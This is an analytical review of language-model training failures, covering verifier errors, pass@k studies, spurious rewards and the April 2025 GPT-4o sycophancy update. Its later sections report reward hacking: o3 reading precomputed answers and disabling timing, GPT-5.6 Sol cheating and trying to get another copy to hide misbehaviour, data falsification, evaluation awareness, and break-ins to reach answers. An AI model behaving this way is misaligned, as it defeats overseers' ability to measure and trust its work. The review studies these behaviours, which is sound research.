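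If a student has already learned what a good answer is, a modest evaluator should be enough, and errors in its labels should matter little unless they form a pattern that is easy to copy. The results on the language tasks roughly fit this prediction. But these experiments measured how well the student classified answers that others had written. Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant against the student reward models, so they could not tell whether those models would remain reliable under optimization.

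## Experiments in which the training target is already correct

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace a fallible judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. If the program makes no mistakes, the target and the evaluator both score every right answer above every wrong one, so neither can explain the trained model's remaining errors. Those errors must come from optimization or from a capability limit. This reasoning does not cover abstention, because right-or-wrong grading is still a poor target when the model should decline to give answers that are likely to be wrong.

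### Errors in exact checks

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the mistakes that checking programs make. Programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. Tests for code often accept wrong solutions, because a few tests cannot cover every case. For 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, an automated search found a faulty solution that passed all the tests.

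Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference that training can learn from is

J = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has a J of 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones, so its J was about 0.50.

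If the errors are random and J is positive, training should still move in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5 7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30 per cent of the questions.

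Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Final accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent when the checker was correct.

A right answer reached by wrong reasoning is a different kind of fault, because the checker has worked as specified. If developers want sound reasoning, a target based only on the final answer is mis-specified. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find the rule behind some labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answers gave the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of the hard puzzles.

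Most of the experiments below use mathematical problems with short answers. Rule-based checkers work well on these problems, since at least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are correct.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell an optimization failure from a capability limit, researchers ask whether the model can produce a right answer at all. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Simply making k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they make a larger number n, count the c right ones, and calculate

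pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 20 per cent. For five attempts, C(8, 5) is 56 and C(10, 5) is 252, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent.

If each attempt has a known probability p of being right, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Many problems therefore count as solved under pass@256 even though a user who asked once would almost certainly get a wrong answer.

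Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems in 10 per cent of attempts before training, then solve one in 90 per cent of attempts and never solve the other after training.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

### Whether training adds new ability

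Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version.

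In their most controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Problems | Measure | Before training | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | pass@1 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| | pass@256 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
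| New, same collection | pass@1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| | pass@256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH-500 | pass@1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| | pass@256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

The gains at one attempt are much larger than the losses at 256 attempts. The losses also took time to appear. On MATH-500, the model was still slightly ahead of its starting point after 150 steps.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training adds no new ability and only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The result was similar on a sample of programming tasks, where the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

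Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64 per cent of the problems. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind every right answer to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of six such problems, and the trained model on four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because random code almost never passes a full set of tests.

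On the new problems, the base model solved 69.1 per cent within 256 attempts, but the trained model solved only 28.3 per cent at the first attempt (pass@1). If solving a problem within 256 attempts shows that the model is capable of solving it, most of this gap of about 41 points is a shortfall in optimization. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, which did little to close the gap, as pass@1 on the new problems ranged only from 23.8 to 28.1 per cent. Training for three times as long raised pass@1 by 16.4 points on the practised problems but by only 3.2 on the new ones, so more optimization towards the same target mostly taught the model the problems it was practising on. Closing the rest of the gap may take many more problems. If that would exceed a moderate amount of training, part of the gap is a capability limit.

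A model trained on worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. The solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model lacked, so this training removed a capability limit.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that training can make a model more reliable where it already succeeds, while the model loses access to other correct solutions. In some of the models, token choices became more varied while final answers became less varied. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is still exploring different answers.

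*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training does create new abilities. Its argument starts from the fact that errors compound over a chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time completes five steps in 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent, of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 per cent, the model completes all five in 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. A problem that seemed impossible becomes solvable, even though the model has only improved at steps it could already do.

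To test this, the researchers invented four systems of symbols with their own rules of combination. In one, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single combinations and tested them on 800 chains of two to five combinations. They counted a problem as beyond a model if none of 128 attempts succeeded, and as within its ability if at least 12.5 per cent did. After training, 22.6 per cent of the problems that had been beyond the models were within their ability, and the average success rate on these had risen from zero to 60 per cent.

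The two groups disagree partly because they use different numbers of attempts. If a model solves a problem in 0.24 per cent of attempts, it has a 73 per cent chance of never solving it in 128 attempts, so Wang and colleagues would usually count the problem as beyond the model. The same model has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used for AIME, so they would usually count it as solvable.

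The definition of a capability limit used here avoids this dispute because it depends on what a model can do after moderate training, not on how often it succeeds before that training. Wang and colleagues trained their models for only 100 steps, so the problems those models became able to solve were not capability limits.

Because their systems were invented, the model also could not have seen the answers in pretraining, as it might have with real competition problems. But the experiment does not show that real mathematics divides into steps that a model can practise separately. Yue and colleagues used realistic problems, but they tested only certain training methods and lengths, and longer or more varied training might add abilities that theirs did not.

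Wang and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma became worse at some individual combinations they had mastered before training, while Qwen lost little. The reward is an average over all the problems, so a model can improve overall while getting worse at some of them, much as in the invented test of two problems.

### When no attempt succeeds

A right-or-wrong reward provides no training signal on a problem if all the model's attempts fail. If a model succeeds in 0.5 per cent of attempts and the optimizer compares eight attempts at a time, 96 per cent of the groups of eight contain no success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters by changing the starting model and the reward separately.

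In a simple version, a model had to produce a certain line from a film. Qwen2 7B produced it in 3.5 per cent of attempts before training and 99.9 per cent after training with a right-or-wrong reward. With the same reward, Qwen3 1.7B rose from 0.5 per cent to only 10 per cent, but it reached nearly 50 per cent when the reward instead gave more credit to outputs that differed from the line by fewer letters.

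The researchers then used an AIME problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. They compared a reward for the final answer alone with one that also gave credit for each of five solution steps, as judged by a language model. They started training from Qwen2.5 7B, a version they had fine-tuned on the correct answer, and a version they had trained to avoid it. The table gives the percentage of 128 attempts that were correct.

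| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the answer only | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Replacing the answer-only reward raised the score by 82 points when training started from the unmodified model. Keeping that reward but starting from the fine-tuned model raised it by 76 points. Making both changes helped no more than making one, so each removed the same obstacle, which was that the model almost never produced a right answer to reinforce. Researchers who varied only one of these factors would have attributed the failure to that factor.

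Both rewards are highest for a complete, correct solution, so the step-by-step reward made the same goal easier to reach, and the poor result with the answer-only reward was a failure of optimization. But the judge knew the five steps, so its scores also gave the model information about how to solve the problem. The model trained on the same problem it was tested on, so the result shows that detailed rewards can teach a solution, but it is little evidence of whether they improve the model's mathematics in general.

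The last row of the table is useful because the researchers knew what the model could do before they suppressed the ability. The unmodified model sometimes solved the problem, but once the right answer had stopped appearing, neither reward brought it back. The step-by-step reward still raised the model's average score to about 0.6, so the model regained some of the steps. Failure to bring out an ability with reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model never had it. The suppression may have destroyed part of the ability as well as hiding it, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

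### Rewards that carry no information

When a model improves after training with a correct reward, the correctness of the reward may not be the reason. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model that had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers also produced large gains. The same rewards did not help Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

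Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a feature of the optimizer that stops an update from pushing a token's probability any further once it has changed by a set proportion. Without clipping, the rewards should cancel out, since they raise a given token's probability as often as they lower it. If the limit is 20 per cent, upward pushes on a token with a probability of 2 per cent stop counting when it reaches 2.4 per cent. For a token at 90 per cent, the upper limit would be 108 per cent, which it can never reach, so clipping blocks only downward pushes, once the probability falls below 72 per cent. Over many updates, likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math included working through problems by writing code.

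*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studied clipping and concluded that under random rewards it mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

Making likely answers more likely helps only if they tend to be right. If a model answers a question correctly in 60 per cent of attempts, strengthening its most common answer moves its accuracy towards 100 per cent. Accuracy falls towards zero if the model gives the right answer in 30 per cent of attempts and a particular wrong one in 50 per cent. Clay and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained models with random rewards on 100 mathematical problems. Qwen2.5-Math improved, while a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on school-level word problems. Olmo 3's scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions fell by only 2 or 3 points. With random rewards on 10,000 prompts covering many subjects,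 its scores on all of these tests eventually collapsed.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) confirms that the starting model itself matters. It compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one after another 5 billion tokens of training. The outcomes differed even though both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so luck in which answers earned a reward cannot explain the difference.

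One objection to the size of the gain on MATH-500 is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in this and similar papers with official or standardised measurements and found them understated. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the work, gives the starting score as 49.4 per cent in the paper and 64.3 per cent in the critics' comparison. If the higher figure is right and the final scores stand, random rewards gained 6.5 points and correct ones 14.2, so random rewards achieved less than half the gain from correct rewards, instead of nearly three quarters. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the starting score was low partly because the prompt format did not suit a base model. Part of the measured gain may then have come from the model getting used to the format.

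The other objection is that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and again found that random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math 7B, but did little for Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the evidence, when shown the first 60 per cent of each test problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. A model that can reproduce the questions has probably seen the answers too, and random rewards may only have made it repeat them more reliably. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its training datasets are among the sources that Qwen's developers listed. But those datasets contain the problems used for reinforcement learning, so their absence from the list does not show that the test problems were absent from pretraining.

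Even after these corrections, the result supports the idea that models can do better than their ordinary answers suggest. Random rewards contain no mathematics, so any improvement they produced must have come from something already in the model, whether skill, memorised answers or familiarity with the format. But this also means that an improvement after a change of target does not show that the old target was at fault, because a meaningless target might have produced some of the same improvement.

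A run with random rewards would show how much of a gain comes from training in general, and testing several model families would show whether the gain depends on one family's pretraining data. The earlier comparison of a plain reward with a confidence reward is less exposed to this problem, because both runs used reinforcement learning, and a random reward could not have taught the model to report high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong.

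### Learning to judge and learning to write

Correct labels can also teach a model to rank answers without teaching it to write them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows how this happens in models trained with DPO, whose score for an answer is

β × ln(π / π₀)

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. If training triples the probability of a right answer from one in a billion to three in a billion and leaves a wrong one unchanged, the model ranks the right answer higher but will still almost never produce it.

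The billion-parameter model that learned to check closed paths through a network, but not to produce them, picked the valid path in 99.3 per cent of new cases. Its training labels contained no errors and it learned to apply them almost perfectly, so neither the target nor the evaluator explains why it failed to produce valid paths. DPO may not have made those paths likely enough, which would be an optimization problem, or the model may be too small to learn to find them with moderate training, which would be a capability limit.

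The same scoring method explains why DPO models often rank answers less accurately than separate reward models do. A separate reward model bases its score on the activations, which tend to be similar for two answers with the same meaning. A DPO model's score depends on the exact tokens, so training that raises the score of one answer may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In tests, separate reward models usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers more accurately, but DPO models did as well or better on answers from a new subject.

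In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to judge answers could improve the answers it writes. They trained each of three Qwen2.5 models in two ways on the same 17,000 math problems. One run rewarded the model for correct answers. In the other, the model wrote answers, a program marked them, and the model received a reward only for judging correctly whether each answer was right. In the table, accuracy is an average over six sets of math problems, and judging is the percentage of correct verdicts on another model's solutions.

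| Model size | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge gave about the same accuracy as training to answer, with shorter answers. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem after training to judge and 4,458 after training to answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves answering but learning to answer does not improve judging. Their results for the two smaller models support the second claim, but in the largest model, training to answer improved judging almost as much as training to judge did.

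Equal accuracy would also mean little if neither kind of training had improved the models much. When the smallest model took a majority vote over many answers to each MATH-500 problem, it scored 52.2 per cent before training, 54.2 after training to answer and 55.2 after training to judge. All three models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so a run with random rewards would help show how much of the improvement came from learning to judge.

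Alternating between training to answer and training to judge raised average accuracy over training only to answer by 2.5 points for the smallest model, 0.9 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest. It gave the best results for the smallest and largest models, while the middle one did about as well when trained only to judge. Both kinds of training used the same correctness labels, so training only to answer had not made full use of them. This suggests a small shortfall in optimization, though the judging phases also took extra computation.

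## What deployed models show

The experiments described so far changed one part of training at a time, mostly in models small enough to retrain cheaply. Released assistants are larger and have had far more training, but developers change many things between versions and disclose only some of those changes. So a difference between two released models can be consistent with one explanation without ruling out the others.

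### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the developers' account.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model handled memory from earlier conversations, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

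A small change in the weights of the primary signal and the thumbs signal can reverse which answer training favours, even if both signals stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal gives 0.6 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.4 to one that agrees, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the correction scores 0.6 − 0.3w and the agreement scores 0.4 + 0.3w. The correction scores higher when w is below one third, and the agreement scores higher when w is above it.

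OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new version did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as the new reward, so it was likely to miss the same problems as the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

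Under the definitions used here, the fault was mainly in the target. The voters reported what they liked, and OpenAI decided to reward that and how much weight to give it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so one could instead call it the target and the voters a bad evaluator, but nobody had asked the voters to apply it. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports this view of the target. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

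Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A capability limit cannot explain the flattery, because the earlier version had already given more balanced answers. But the rollback reversed all the changes together, so it does not show how much of the flattery came from the votes. It also only restored the earlier quality, so it shows that a worse target had made GPT-4o worse, but not how much a better one would have improved it.

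Another case at OpenAI began with an error in the reward model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a reward model that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those outputs, which made the reward model's error part of the new models' training target, and several models became fixated on creatures.

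### Similar accuracy, different error rates

On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

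o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. If o4-mini had abstained as often as the newer model by withholding answers at random, it would have given about 12 fewer right answers per 100 questions. The newer model gave only 2 fewer than o4-mini did. It may have been better at withholding answers that were wrong, or it may have been able to answer more questions correctly to begin with.

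The two models come from different generations, and comparing them does not show which differences in their training mattered. Kalai and colleagues' forced-guessing test helps because it used a single model, GPT-5-mini. When the model had to guess every time, its results were close to o4-mini's, so a difference in willingness to guess could account for most of the gap in error rates. The theory of guessing predicts such a difference between models trained under different incentives, but the difference is not direct evidence of what those incentives were.

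Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, abstained more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them identify questions they could not answer correctly. But o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, abstained on only 1 per cent of the questions.

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was still poor at choosing when to answer. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, it would score −4 per 100 questions, slightly worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining from all of them.

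### Factuality and honesty in 2026

Models released since then are more accurate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test designed by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, it answered 70.8 per cent correctly.

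The model did less well on questions in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. It replied that it was unsure on 55.2 per cent of these questions and was wrong on 12.1 per cent. If the remaining 32.7 per cent were right, about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. The summary describes this as well calibrated, but whether the model abstained often enough depends on how heavily errors are penalised. On the same assumption, with one point for each right answer, it would score 20.6 points per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost one point, and −3.6 if each lost three.

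OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on real conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models did little reasoning. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, the choice of conversations biased the comparison against Sol. The test also measured only errors, so Astra could have improved by knowing more or by making fewer claims.

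Tests of honesty about the model's own work are easier to interpret, because a model needs no outside knowledge to report that it has not done something. In one test, OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. A model failed if its final message did not acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as a claim to have checked something, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that the rate on an internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. That benchmark seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities rather than about the world.

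OpenAI had changed both the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, and Astra is also a more capable model. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model trained on the same types of data as Astra, allows a closer comparison. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of health questions (60.8 against 60.5) and lower on another (53.2 against 57.0). But GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test nearly 16 times as often and misrepresented its coding work nearly 8 times as often. Honesty therefore improved greatly without a matching gain in medical ability, as one would expect if the older model's training target was the problem. Shorter answers may explain part of the difference in honesty, since they contain fewer claims that could be false. GPT-6 Sol's answers to the second set of health questions were about 45 per cent shorter.

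Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, also found an improvement. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples at one setting, and 50.6 per cent at a higher one, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

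OpenAI partly addressed this by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers kept only the cases in which neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags. This filter would miss cases in which a model suspected it was being evaluated but did not write that down.

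### Models that exploit flaws in scoring

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports many cases of models cheating on tests while recognising that their users would object. This behaviour is close to what the claim about the training target describes. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code instead searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism needed to time the work properly.

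METR then asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" in 10 out of 10 attempts. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit. METR contrasts the cases where o3 answered "no" with older examples, such as a program that was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no general knowledge of what the game's designers wanted. Lack of understanding could explain the older failures, but it does not explain why o3 cheated on tasks where it correctly answered "no".

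Under the definition introduced with Codex, a model is intent misaligned only if it can also produce what the user wanted. METR's question did not test that, and o3 may have been unable to write a program fast enough to score well honestly. METR also asked the question after o3 had chosen its plan, and the question drew attention to the user's intention. The answer shows that o3 could recognise the problem, but not that this recognition influenced its choice of plan.

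Clearer instructions barely helped on another task, for which METR added different sentences to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. According to MIRI, o3 cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 per cent when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended, though with so few runs the increase could easily be chance. It still cheated in 70 per cent of runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences.

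METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring program. These runs were tests, so the model earned no reward for cheating. METR infers that it had learned to cheat while training on similar tasks with flawed scoring. If so, the training target was at fault where the scoring rule itself rewarded a shortcut, and the evaluator was at fault where a program misapplied a sound rule.

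Instructions made much more difference in a later test of Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited it. Its reasoning often covered what the exercise allowed, so it had identified the question as relevant. Its reasoning also often included the possibility that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

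Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same standard setup, and the model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

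| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It also cautions that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised what people wanted is more indirect than for o3. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which would make little sense unless the model represented that people would object. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions.

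The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours does not measure how much a mis-specified target harms performance, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly and failed others. A test in OpenAI's system card helps to separate these possibilities. Researchers took especially difficult hacking problems and placed a second copy of the answer in a system outside the assigned task, where it was easier to reach. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to break into that system in 55.4 per cent of cases. Astra, which OpenAI had penalised for cheating on other tasks during training, never did, but it solved only 1.3 per cent of the assigned problems. On these problems, better behaviour removed the false successes but left nearly all of them unsolved, much as penalising wrong answers removes guesses without supplying the missing facts.

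### Checkable and open-ended work

If a mis-specified training target mainly limits the quality of models' answers, models should improve fastest where developers can specify success exactly. The clearest example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when the set launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

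The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) that it found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score would have been only about 9 per cent on the rest, so the corrections cannot explain much of the rise.

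Results on other tests are less regular. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra, using scores from OpenAI. The last column gives the share of the older model's gap to 100 that the newer model closed.

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Exact answers | 83.0 | 97.6 | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completed computer tasks | 37.3 | 57.9 | 33% |
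| BrowseComp | Short answers found on the web | 90.4 | 91.5 | 11% |
| HealthBench Professional | Written criteria for medical answers | 60.5 | 64.7 | 11% |

Progress on the open-ended medical answers was slow, but no slower than on BrowseComp, whose answers are easy to check. An exact target evidently does not guarantee rapid progress. A score of 100 may not be achievable on every test. OpenAI also corrects HealthBench scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

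Research is a more demanding case of open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

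The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it failed in similar ways.

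Copies of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. They identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked data. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not rethink the project. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign of a generation-verification gap. But they add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

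One reading is that the difficulty of specifying a training target limits this kind of work. A program can reward a model for a correct proof or a faster algorithm, but developers have no comparable way to reward it for choosing a revealing experiment or giving up on a bad idea. The agents tended to stop early even though they had the means to continue, which fits this reading. Another AI research experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite also fits, because there the agents were given a measure of success. They looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and a program scored each method by the accuracy of the resulting model. The agents reportedly did better than the human researchers used for comparison.

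The other explanation is that open-ended research is harder. A task that comes with a measure of success has part of the research already done, since much of the difficulty lies in deciding what would answer the question. The original papers took months and used far more computing time. An agent that recognises its data are hand-picked still has to work out what to use instead, and the agents found few good replacements for their first ideas. Preliminary runs without extended reasoning produced worse papers, which suggests that ability or computation was part of the limit.

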